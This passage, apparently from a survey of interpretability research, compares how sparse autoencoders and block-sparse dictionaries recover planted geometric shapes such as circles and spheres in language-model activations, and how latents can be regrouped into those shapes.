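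*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one SAE design, a one-step version of OMP and the trained encoder chose sets of latents that overlapped by about 82%. Recalculating the coefficients lowered the relative error by 0.024.

However, a better encoder can't produce capture unless the dictionary also changes. On the eight-latent circle, the first latent OMP selects changes every 45°, so even the idealised decoder uses different latents on different parts of the circle.

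### The sparsity sweep

To see which outcome occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on the 48-shape collection, with $k$ set to 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25. Each training run made ten passes through the samples. The loss was the absolute reconstruction error plus a term to revive dead latents.

The dictionary was large enough for the compact solution, which would use two latents for each of the collection's 126 dimensions, or 252 latents, about half of those available. Any failure to find that solution therefore came from the limit on the number of active latents, the encoder or the training.

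They describe three phases as $k$ grows. At low $k$, different shapes share latents. At intermediate $k$, a compact set of latents spans each shape's subspace. At high $k$, many redundant latents fire at each point and individual latents become less specific. They track these changes using support size and spread, averaged over all eight kinds of shape.

Some of the growth in support size follows automatically from raising $k$. Exactly $k$ latents fire on every sample, so at most $10k$ of them can fire on at least 10% of a shape's points. This ceiling rises from 30 at $k = 3$ to 250 at $k = 25$. Comparing the support size with the ceiling would show how much of the growth reflects a change in how the SAE represents shapes.

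The paper plots restricted R² separately for each kind of shape, but its text doesn't rank the shapes. Geometry suggests an order at $k = 4$, where each of the four active shapes gets one active latent on average. A centred segment needs two latents, but never more than one at a time. With 11 latents per shape (roughly the average) and one active at a time, a circle loses about 2.7% of its variance and a sphere at least 17%. Segments should therefore have the lowest reconstruction error, followed by circles. Segments may still have a low restricted R², because they need two latents and so their score at $n = 1$ can't exceed 0.5.

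### Is the best budget really four?

Bhalla and colleagues report the middle phase at different values of $k$ depending on the measure. Restricted R² peaks near $k = 4$, but the coupling matrices show the cleanest groups when $k$ is about 8 to 16.

Four active latents are too few for full capture. The average embedding dimension in the collection is about 2.6, so four active shapes need about 10 or 11 active latents, even when each axis has a latent at both ends. The number ranges from 4 for a sample with four segments to 16 for one with four tori. A budget of 10 is too small for about half the samples, while 14 is enough for nearly all. Bhalla and colleagues say in their discussion of the theorem that the sparsity should match the embedding dimension.

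With only four active latents, most circles and spheres get one each. A dictionary can then do no better on a circle than shatter it, and 11 tiles with one latent each would give a restricted R² of only 0.18 at $n = 2$. Four latents along the axes would score 0.50, but two of them have to fire at most points on the circle. SAEs allowed more active latents should have scored higher if they had learned this compact solution.

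The larger budgets most likely led to dilution instead. Restricted R² keeps only a few latents, so it falls when the SAE spreads the same contribution over more of them. A peak at $k = 4$ would then show that dilution occurs at larger values, not that the SAE captured the shapes at 4. The evidence for a drop below 4 is also weak, since the sweep has only one setting there, $k = 3$, which allows fewer active latents than there are shapes.

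The range of 8 to 16 agrees better with the count of dimensions, but clean groups don't prove capture either. Bhalla and colleagues point out that capture and shattering both produce well-defined groups, but with opposite signs. Reporting the signs inside each group would show which occurred.

The match between $k = 4$ and the four active shapes may be a coincidence. To test this, an experimenter could plant only segments in one data set and only spheres in another, with four active in both. If the best $k$ depends on the number of active shapes, it should be the same for both data sets. If it depends on embedding dimensions, it should be about 4 for the segments and about 12 for the spheres.

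### What happens at low $k$

Bhalla and colleagues call the low-$k$ phase shattering, but what they report there doesn't fit their definition of shattering. Under that definition, a shattered shape has local latents that exclude one another, which should give strong negative couplings and clear groups. At low $k$, they instead report latents shared between shapes, and weak group structure.

The description fits mixing better. An SAE with three latents for four shapes has to ignore one shape or use latents that respond to combinations of shapes. Mixing is a separate failure because the latents are no longer specific to any one shape. An experimenter could check for it by counting the planted shapes each latent responds to, which none of the four measures does.

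The order of the outcomes also depends on the measure used to rank them. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, places dilution between shattering and capture, which matches how widely each latent fires. In the sweep, dilution comes after capture because it appears at the largest budgets of active latents.

### Telling the outcomes apart

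Restricted R² and support size can be used to tell compact solutions from tiling. For a compact solution to a centred shape, restricted R² should be near 1 by $n = 2k_i$, with latents chosen by their actual activations. For an off-centre shape, $n = k_i$ can be enough. If restricted R² is still rising well beyond that, spread and couplings help to distinguish shattering from dilution.

| Measure | Capture | Shattering | Dilution | What it can hide |
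|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted R² | near 1 with a few latents | rises slowly | rises slowly | a poor choice of latents can look like a poor dictionary |
| Support size | $k_i$ to $2k_i$ | large | large | latents that cover small patches |
| Spread | high | near 0 | intermediate to high | a mix of broad and narrow latents, because it is a median |
| Cohesion | positive | strongly negative | mixed | the strength of each coupling, because it counts only signs |

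All four should be reported separately for each shape, since an average over captured segments and shattered spheres can look like moderate dilution everywhere. For a circle, a useful check is to plot each latent's tuning curve, which is its activation against the planted angle. Four broad humps that each cover half the circle suggest the compact solution, and many such humps suggest dilution. Narrow humps with little overlap indicate shattering.

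## Regrouping latents into the shape they cover

With planted data, the generator's records show which latents fire on a given circle. Someone who has only a trained dictionary must first find a group of latents that might cover one shape, then redraw the shape from that group. Engels and colleagues redraw a group as follows:

1. run activations through the SAE, skipping any input on which no latent in the group fires;
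2. set every latent outside the group to zero and decode the rest;
3. plot the decoded vectors along their main axes of variation (their principal components), and look for a circle or compute the separability and mixture indices.

Finding the group is harder. Researchers have used two kinds of evidence: where the latents' decoder directions point, and when the latents fire.

### Clustering by decoder direction

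Engels and colleagues reason that the latents tiling a circle lie in the same plane, so neighbours point in similar directions. Linking every pair whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold then forms a chain around the whole circle, even though latents on opposite sides have a similarity of −1.

The method therefore works only if the SAE places latents close enough together around the circle. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours, so they form a chain at a threshold of 0.5. Four latents along the axes have a similarity of 0, so they do not form a chain. Spheres need more latents than circles do, since 12 latents spread as evenly as possible over an ordinary sphere have a similarity of 0.45 to their nearest neighbours, which is below the threshold.

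Engels and colleagues first tried the method on their two planted circles in ten dimensions, using an SAE with 64 latents. Each latent that stayed alive lay almost exactly in the plane of one circle. Spectral clustering, which splits a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups by cutting where the links are weakest, put the latents for each plane in a separate group. Decoding each group alone recovered its circle almost exactly. This was an easy test, because latents in perpendicular planes have zero similarity and the experimenters set the number of groups to two.

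They then used spectral clustering to group about 25,000 latents from a public SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. They looked through plots of about 500 clusters and found three circles: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. An automatic ranking would have saved most of that work. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Finding all three this way would still have meant looking through 25 other clusters, and the ranking is sensitive to the formula. Scoring each cluster by the better of its positions on the two indices moved months to 105th.

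Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering to be practical, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting. The two circles contained some sensible extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The number of neighbours hardly affected whether they found the days, but too low a similarity threshold merged all the latents into one cluster, and too high a threshold left each on its own.

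The search found five circles in about 2,500 inspected clusters. Engels and colleagues don't know whether language models contain few such shapes, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether they failed to find or recognise them. The similarities above suggest that their clustering would miss many shapes that an SAE covers coarsely, especially those with more than two dimensions.

Another option is to look for latents that share a small subspace, whether or not any two of them are close together. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with k-subspace clustering, which assigns each decoder direction to the best-fitting of several small subspaces. The study looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, which a model could use to represent probabilities over several alternatives. On a small transformer whose training data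 had five known components of this kind, the procedure recovered all five, with a mean R² of 0.61. In principle, it could also group four latents that lie along a circle's axes. But any two directions lie in a common plane, so a good fit is evidence of shared structure only if the group has more latents than the subspace has dimensions.

### Grouping by firing statistics

The simplest firing statistic is co-activation, or how often two latents fire on the same input. It can mislead, because a latent that fires on nearly every input co-activates with nearly every other latent, and two latents may fire together only because both are linked to a third.

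Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists use to describe which neurons fire together. It ignores how strongly each latent fires. If $s_a$ is $1$ when latent $a$ is on and $-1$ when it is off, the probability of a whole on/off pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b + \sum_a h_a s_a\Big)$$

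The field $h_a$ accounts for how often latent $a$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ab}$ describes the direct link between latents $a$ and $b$. With the other latents held fixed, switching $b$ on multiplies the odds that $a$ is on by $e^{4J_{ab}}$. A coupling of 0.5 raises those odds about sevenfold, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor. A coupling of zero means that the two latents are independent given the rest.

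An exact fit would require summing over every possible pattern, and there are $2^{512}$ of them for the SAEs trained on the 48 planted shapes. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise a pseudo-likelihood: they predict each latent from all the others and choose the fields and couplings that give the best predictions. They add a penalty that suppresses weak couplings, and choose its strength using a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity.

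To extract groups, they apply Louvain community detection to the absolute values of the couplings. This algorithm searches for a division of the latents into groups with stronger internal couplings than expected by chance. They use absolute values because negative couplings can also link latents that cover the same shape. Latents that capture a shape activate together, so their couplings are positive, while latents that shatter it activate on different inputs, so their couplings are negative. A diluted shape has positive couplings between overlapping patches and negative couplings between distant ones.

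On the 48 planted shapes, the strong couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes. Decoding through the recovered groups reproduced all eight kinds of shape.

TopK can bias the fitted couplings. Exactly $k$ latents fire on every input, so counting the others that fire reveals whether a given latent is on. The fit can capture this dependence by making all couplings more negative, which would make shattering look more common than it is. Reading a zero coupling as "no direct link" also depends on a theorem that assumes every on/off pattern is possible, and TopK rules out most of them. BatchTopK relaxes the requirement that exactly $k$ latents fire on each input.

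Negative couplings also take a lot of data to detect. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 1,000, they fire together about once in a million tokens. It therefore takes several million tokens to show that two latents this rare fire together less often than chance, but far fewer to detect a strong tendency to fire together.

The last problem is in the validation step, where Bhalla and colleagues look for low-dimensional structure by checking whether the variance of each group's latent activations drops sharply after the first few principal components. A circle perfectly shattered into eight latents that fire one at a time would fail this check, because the activations vary about equally along seven components even though the decoded vectors lie in a plane. Checking the decoded vectors instead would avoid the error.

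### Five measures compared on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related, using SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of three known shapes (colours, days of the week and temperature), they used labelled examples to pick the top three latents. A good measure should give high values for two latents from the same set of three and low values for two from different sets.

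| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | directions | did not separate the shapes |
| Pearson correlation | activation strengths | did not separate the shapes |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint firing relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one fires when the other does | among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | direct link, given the other latents | among the clearest |

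They argue that decoder directions are the wrong evidence for grouping latents, because latents that span a shape compactly may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that cover separate patches needn't point in similar directions. This may be true of many shapes, but the comparison is too small to show it. Nine latents make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a shape, and the judgement depends on how the resulting grids look.

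Decoder clustering worked on the planted circles because many intermediate latents connected the opposite sides, and keeping only three latents per shape also removes those connections. The way the three were selected may have made this worse. If Bhalla and colleagues used their restricted R² procedure, each pick favoured a direction that the earlier picks had left unexplained. On a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, the second pick would be at right angles to the first, with a similarity of zero, even though all eight form a chain at a similarity threshold of 0.5.

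In a real model, a group can contain many more than three latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral 7B that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the set's total activation.

Decoder directions and firing patterns are also related on a large scale. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B by whether they fired within the same 256 tokens. The latents' directions predicted these groups far better than random directions did. But the groups reflected subject matter. Dividing the latents into two groups separated code and mathematics from English text, and adding a third separated short messages and dialogue from long scientific papers. Latents can fire together because they share a topic rather than a shape, and this can mislead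 any method that relies on firing statistics. Counting firings on the same token, as the Ising model does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran their full procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. They report that it recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups, along with an unexpected shape that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They present the procedure as a way to generate hypotheses and call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution" because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

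Projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's decoder directions showed the group's shape more faithfully than decoding the group's own activations. The projection still works when the group is missing some latents, but it also includes interference from every other feature that overlaps with the subspace.

### When shapes tend to occur together

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested regrouping on their 128 planted features, with and without correlations between which features are active. They scored how well each recovered unit reconstructed its best-matching feature. ValuePCA and partial correlation both group latents by firing statistics. Partial correlation measures the correlation that remains between two latents after controlling for the others, so it is closely related to an Ising coupling.

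| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| ValuePCA grouping | 0.60 | 0.41 | 21% |
| Partial-correlation grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 | 79% |

The last column is the improvement over raw latents on correlated features, as a share of the improvement on independent ones. ValuePCA lost most of its advantage and partial correlation kept most of it, which suggests that allowing for the other latents helps. (A dictionary built from blocks, which needs no regrouping, scored 0.77 on both data sets.)

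Controlling for other latents can't entirely remove direct links between latents of different shapes. Suppose two circles are each present on 10% of inputs and together on 3%, and that exactly one of a circle's latents is active whenever that circle is present. If all other latents are off, activating a latent from one circle raises the odds that any given latent from the other is active about fivefold, which gives an Ising coupling of about 0.4. The coupling's sign would help distinguish this link from those within each circle, which are strongly negative, but community detection on absolute values discards the sign. Under dilution, the sign would be less useful because latents on the same shape can also have positive couplings.

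Jerpelea and Ananthram tried Ising-style couplings and latent correlations on SAEs trained on vision models, and had little success with either. They didn't report an Ising score on the planted features.

### Choosing a method and testing a group

Decoder clustering is the better method to try first. It proposes groups from the decoder weights alone, has found circles in two language models, and is less directly affected by features that happen to occur together. If it finds nothing, firing statistics can help find the shapes it is most likely to miss, which are those covered coarsely and those with more than two dimensions. A firing measure that accounts for the other latents is safer. Engels and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by scoring each pair of latents by the larger of its cosine similarity and its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs that activate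 both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. This should help with latents that fire together but point in different directions, though it adds nothing for a shattered shape, whose latents have a Jaccard similarity near zero.

Any group then needs to be compared with random groups of the same size, because a plot can show a shape by chance. Levinson clustered the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and kept 13 groups that looked like triangles or tetrahedra. Three random groups also passed the geometric screening. Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples. No random group passed according to the text and the listed values, although a table caption gives the number as one.

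This comparison was somewhat unfair to the random groups. They had 17 to 51 latents and the real groups had 4 to 26, so in a random group the position usually had to beat the best of a larger set of latents. The test can also reject a real circle, so failing it is weaker evidence against a group than passing it is in favor. For example, a latent that covers Tuesday may predict the words that follow "Tuesday" better than two smooth coordinates do.

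An experimenter can check whether a group has merged two shapes by looking for inputs on which only part of the group fires. In the example of the two correlated circles, 70% of the inputs that contain one circle lack the other. The vectors decoded from those inputs would lie in one plane, while the vectors from inputs with both circles would spread over four dimensions.

Retraining the SAE with a different random seed is another check, provided the experimenter compares the subspaces that the groups span and not their individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For some latents, nearly all the other runs had no counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7, yet together these latents spanned a subspace that the other runs reproduced. That subspace had an effective dimension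 of about 60% of the layer's, so the result is weak evidence about any one small group. A circle probably wouldn't produce such latents, because with only four latents spaced evenly around it, any direction in its plane has a similarity of at least 0.71 to one of them.

Bhalla and colleagues support the check more directly. They compared SAEs of different designs on Llama and found that the decoder directions agreed only weakly, but the SAEs' activations agreed strongly in how they arranged the points of a given shape. A false group is unlikely to pass, because two random planes in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

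The most demanding check is whether changing the activation within the group's subspace changes the model's output as predicted. This check also needs a random baseline. When Levinson pushed the model towards different corners of each shape, the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36 on how often the text changed as intended, and only one real group scored higher, at 0.42.

Engels and colleagues tested a clearer prediction, that moving a point around the days circle should change the model's answer to "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle within the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and used it to replace one day with another. This shifted the model's output towards the new answer almost as much as using a circle fitted directly to labelled activations from that layer. The average logit difference was −2.01 for the circle from the clustered plane and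 −2.58 for the directly fitted one (lower is better). When they reused both circles on layer 6, the one from the clustered plane still worked (−2.32), but the other had almost no effect (0.03).

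## Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

Regrouping starts from an SAE that has already broken a shape into pieces. A more direct approach groups the dictionary's directions before training and switches each group on or off as a whole. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls such dictionaries block-sparse featurizers.

### Charging for blocks instead of coordinates

Block $g$ has a small matrix $D_g$, whose columns are its decoder directions, and a short list of coordinates $z_g$. Ideally, the dictionary would choose the coordinates that minimise

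$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\big|\{g : z_g \ne 0\}\big|$$

The second term counts the active blocks. The coordinates of an active block can take any values, positive or negative, without increasing this term.

A two-dimensional block that spans the plane of a circle reconstructs the point at angle $\theta$ and radius $r$ exactly, with coordinates $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$, and the penalty is one block at every angle and radius. Adding blocks in the same plane can't lower the reconstruction error or the penalty, so tiling the circle doesn't improve the loss. This also holds if the penalty is the sum of the blocks' lengths $\lVert z_g \rVert$ instead of their number. On a unit circle, one block makes that sum 1 everywhere, which is the lower bound that ordinary latents only approach as their number grows.

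However, the objective doesn't penalize splitting the circle between two blocks either. If both blocks span the circle's plane and each handles half of the points, the error is still zero and each point still uses only one block.

Fel and colleagues derive the count from a statistical model. Each block is on with probability $p$, and its coordinates then fall anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ with equal probability. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable coordinates are those that minimise the objective above, with

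$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ is the volume of the ball. They infer that wider blocks cost more, because the volume grows as $R^b$ for a block of $b$ dimensions. But this depends on the units of measurement. If $R$ is 0.1, the volume is 0.2 in one dimension and 0.03 in two, which makes the wider block cheaper. The derivation supports counting blocks, but it doesn't determine how much to charge for their width.

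### Three selection rules

No efficient method finds the best set of active blocks in general, so Fel and colleagues offer three approximations.

| Design | How it computes the coordinates | Which blocks stay on | Decoder constraint or extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | a separate linear encoder | the $k$ longest | limited overall size for each block |
| Grassmannian | the decoder's transpose, times one learned scale | the $k$ longest | perpendicular unit directions within each block |
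| Group Lasso | a separate linear encoder | those longer than a learned threshold | penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths |

The Group Lasso rule also shortens the blocks it keeps. With a threshold of 1, the block $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(2.4, 3.2)$, which has length 4. This reduces the feature's strength but preserves its direction, and therefore its position on a circle. A ReLU on each coordinate would confine the block to a cone, so none of the three designs uses one.

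All three rules depend only on a block's length. Rotating the axes inside a block changes the coordinates but not the length or the reconstruction, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues interpret the length as how strongly a feature is present. To find the position on the feature, they compute the principal components of the block's decoded contributions. If the planted feature were the week, the block would be labeled "day of the week", and each day would be a direction within it.

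### Recovery on planted shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the designs on the same kind of 128-feature collection that Jerpelea and Ananthram later used, without noise, and evaluated them on 100,000 new samples. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence, decoded that block alone, and computed R² against the shape's true contribution. For the SAE, they used as many latents as the shape's embedding dimension. They varied the block width, the number of blocks and how many were active, and reported each design at its best setting. The best setting for the Vanilla design was 256 four-dimensional blocks with four active.

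| Dictionary | Mean R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| The three block designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE here is the Vanilla design with one-dimensional blocks, so its activations can be negative and two latents are enough for a centred circle. An SAE with non-negative activations can't score well with so few latents, but that limit doesn't explain the 0.53, because this SAE could have represented the shapes compactly.

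SMixAE and MFA are two other designs from 2026 that use small subspaces. Both needed repairs, and MFA's was more basic. SMixAE applies a rectifier, which suppresses negative values, before computing each group's coordinates, and it selects groups across a whole batch. Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected groups separately for each sample. They report only the combined effect of these changes, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

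### Why averages cannot separate sums

MFA, short for mixture of factor analysers, models each activation as coming from one of several small subspaces. When more than one subspace is plausible, it averages the candidate reconstructions with weights that add up to 1. This suits data in which one shape is active at a time. But if four shapes of equal size are active in perpendicular subspaces and each gets a weight of 1/4, MFA reconstructs every shape at a quarter of its true size, which leaves 9/16 of the variance unexplained. The 44% it explains is close to the 47% at which Fel and colleagues saw MFA's overall reconstruction level off.

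Their repair keeps the subspaces MFA learned but drops the averaging. It picks the few subspaces that best fit an activation and solves for their coordinates together, with an optional short round of further training. They call this a heuristic because it abandons MFA's statistical model. Still, the rise from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that MFA had learned useful subspaces but was combining them wrongly.

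Dictionaries of landmark points have a similar problem. Each entry is a location, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few locations. Bhalla and colleagues contrast these dictionaries with dictionaries of directions, and argue that SAE designs modelled on manifold learning cannot recover shapes from their sums. Manifold-learning methods assume that each data point belongs to a single shape.

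Eight landmarks can outline one unit circle well, but landmarks on each circle are not enough when a second unit circle in a perpendicular plane is always active too. Every sample then has length 1.41, while averages of points on the separate circles are never longer than 1. Landmarks could instead lie on the surface that the sums trace out, but covering every pair of positions would take $8 \times 8 = 64$ of them. Each would stand for a position on both circles, so neither circle would have its own entries. With any four of 128 circles active, the same spacing would take about 44 billion landmarks. Landmarks placed far outside the circles, together with one at the origin, could reach the sums, but they would then act as directions rather than locations.

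The difference also appears in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where MFA explained about 55% of the variance and SpaDE, a landmark design, about 62%. Every direction-based SAE that Bhalla and colleagues list explained at least 84%.

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, change what a latent computes. A bilinear latent can multiply two linear readings of the activation, so it can compute a quantity such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. This quantity is constant around a circle, so one latent could detect the whole circle, though finding the angle would take further latents. When the activation is a sum of several shapes, squaring it also produces cross terms between them, so a planted mixture would be a harder test for this design than a single circle.

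### Adding a penalty on rank

The subspace-aware autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi resembles the Vanilla design. It has a separate encoder $E_g$ for each block and keeps the blocks with the longest coordinates. It also has a penalty that limits how many dimensions each block uses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an input to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$, is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix passes on one independent direction. The penalty shrinks all the singular values and can set the small ones to zero.

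Unlike the block count, this penalty discourages two blocks from sharing a shape. On a unit circle with $\lambda = 0.1$, a single block has a loss of 0.19. If two blocks take alternate quarters of the circle, each still needs two dimensions, and the loss is at least 0.33. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result for a feature that fills a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions. If only one block can be active, blocks are at least $d$ wide, and $\lambda$ is below $t^2/d$, then every optimal solution assigns almost the whole sphere to one block.

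Their proof covers only a single feature on its own. In a mixture, the penalty on a block is the same however rarely the block fires, so rare features are at a disadvantage. By the same calculation, a unit circle present on a fraction $p$ of inputs is worth representing only if $\lambda$ is below $p$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best dictionary would leave out a circle that appears on 5% of inputs.

The experiments support using blocks more strongly than they support the rank penalty. On the planted circle, sphere and helix that ordinary SAEs had tiled, one block responded across each whole shape. Dalili and Mahdavi then ran their autoencoder on the 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions that TopK had split up, with four blocks active on each input and the rank penalty now switched off.

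| Feature dimension | Blocks per feature, width 16 | Variance explained | Blocks per feature, width 8 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97.8% | 1.0 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 98.9% | 1.0 | 96.0% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 98.4% | 1.0 | 97.6% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 97.8% | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 95.6% | 2.1 | 83.0% |

Nearly every feature fitted into one 16-dimensional block. With eight-dimensional blocks, the 12- and 16-dimensional features each needed about two, and four active blocks were too few when several such features appeared together. TopK with the same 32 active coordinates explained more variance for features of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions, but only 47% for 16-dimensional features. The block count can overstate success because it measures only whether a block's directions cover the feature, so a block that covers two features at once counts as a success for both.

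In a separate test, Dalili and Mahdavi applied the penalty to blocks of width 10, with features of 1 to 8 dimensions. They measured a block's effective rank as the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the sum of its squared singular values. The penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. The reduction was larger for the one-dimensional features, as it should be, but a block representing a single line still used about four dimensions, so block rank is a poor estimate of a feature's dimension.

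### One shape in two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested the Grassmannian design with 256 blocks of width 3, four of them active. Its mean R² was 0.77, as in the comparison with regrouping, against 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. To test the blocks' stability, they trained ten copies that differed only in random seed. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had their own blocks, but the results for circles, disks and Swiss rolls varied from run to run. Unused dimensions in a block don't explain this difference, since segments leave more of them than circles do.

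Each feature either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to reach it even with eight. When a feature was split across two blocks, they usually held nearly perpendicular components of it, rather than separate regions as in tiling. If a planted circle of the days of the week were split this way, one block could hold the cosine and the other the sine, and the cosine block alone would give Tuesday and Sunday the same position.

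Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first grew more alike, reaching about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axes and that training then reinforces the differences between them, but say they don't fully understand the process. The objective permits this outcome because it doesn't reward merging two blocks.

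Features still split with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would have allowed exactly one block per feature. Raising the number of active blocks from four to six and then eight made the results worse, and at eight every feature split. This matters for real activations, where nobody knows how many features are active and the number probably changes from one input to the next.

Each shape can fit into a single block, since every one had its own block in at least one of the ten runs. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026), which uses labelled objects in images to guide what each block learns, provides stronger evidence. For the planted version, Chang and Krutsylo trained the Vanilla architecture with each shape's presence and true contribution as extra targets. Mean R² reached 0.982, and all 128 shapes scored above 0.90 in every run. Because the model was given the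 answers during training, this result doesn't test whether it can discover the shapes without them, but it does show that splitting comes from training and not from a lack of capacity.

### Why the scores differ

Jerpelea and Ananthram measured 0.77, while Fel and colleagues reported at least 0.93. A more crowded space can't explain the difference, because both studies put 128 features in 128 dimensions with four active.

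The choice of design explains part of the gap. Chang and Krutsylo rebuilt the benchmark with 256 four-dimensional blocks and used separate data for choosing models, matching blocks to shapes and final scoring. Over three runs, the Vanilla design averaged 0.968, Group Lasso 0.933 and Grassmannian 0.868. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian design.

A Grassmannian block probably does worse because it reads and writes along the same directions, so it can't subtract interference. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the circle's block would read $(1.10, 0.87)$ instead of $(0.50, 0.87)$, and the segment's block would read 1.30 instead of 1. A separate encoder can learn to correct both readings.

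The earlier estimate of interference between random subspaces implies that a block of width $b$ picks up about $3b/128$ of unwanted variance. Even with perfect selection, this limits R² to about 0.93 for width 3 and 0.91 for width 4. A block of width 3 could just reach the bottom of the range that Fel and colleagues report. The 0.868 is plausible for width 4 with some selection errors.

Splitting can explain most of the remaining difference. If a quarter of the features keep only half their variance and the others score 0.9, the mean is 0.80. Differences in training may also contribute.

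The two SAE scores aren't comparable either, because 0.36 comes from matching individual latents to features, while 0.53 comes from a rule that allows one latent per embedding dimension. So the advantage of blocks over an SAE depends on the scoring rule as well as the dictionaries.

### Tournament Top-K and mixed block sizes

To prevent splits, Jerpelea and Ananthram have the dictionary select blocks with a rule called Tournament Top-K. For each sample, the rule goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose used directions overlap by more than 0.1 with those of a block already accepted. Each skip counts as a win for the accepted block. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other from then on whenever both are candidates. These comparisons begin after about 16 passes through the data, so that blocks have time to specialise.

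The rule works because two blocks that share a feature can no longer fire together. Each must reconstruct the whole feature when its turn comes, so their subspaces grow more alike until the overlap passes 0.5 and one of them wins. Blocks for different features tend to drift apart and stop meeting. On the data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered features rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The starting value matches the mean R² of 0.77 by coincidence.)

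Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds by looking at overlaps between planted features that they knew had split. In a real network, two related features might share some directions, and the rule could then suppress one of them. A planted test with deliberately overlapping subspaces would show how serious this problem is.

Blocks can also merge features. In some cases, one three-dimensional block represented up to three separate line segments. A plot of its outputs would look three-dimensional, although each feature is a line. Plotting only the outputs for inputs with one of the segments active would reveal the error, because the points would lie along a line.

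Providing blocks of different widths did not solve the problem, because training failed to match them to the features. Under ordinary TopK, three-dimensional blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors and took most of the places, so segments ended up in blocks that were too wide. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's width instead biased selection towards one-dimensional blocks. Penalizing each dimension also failed, as did JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the correct assignment would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. However, once a feature had settled in a block early in training, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

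### Data made to fit the model

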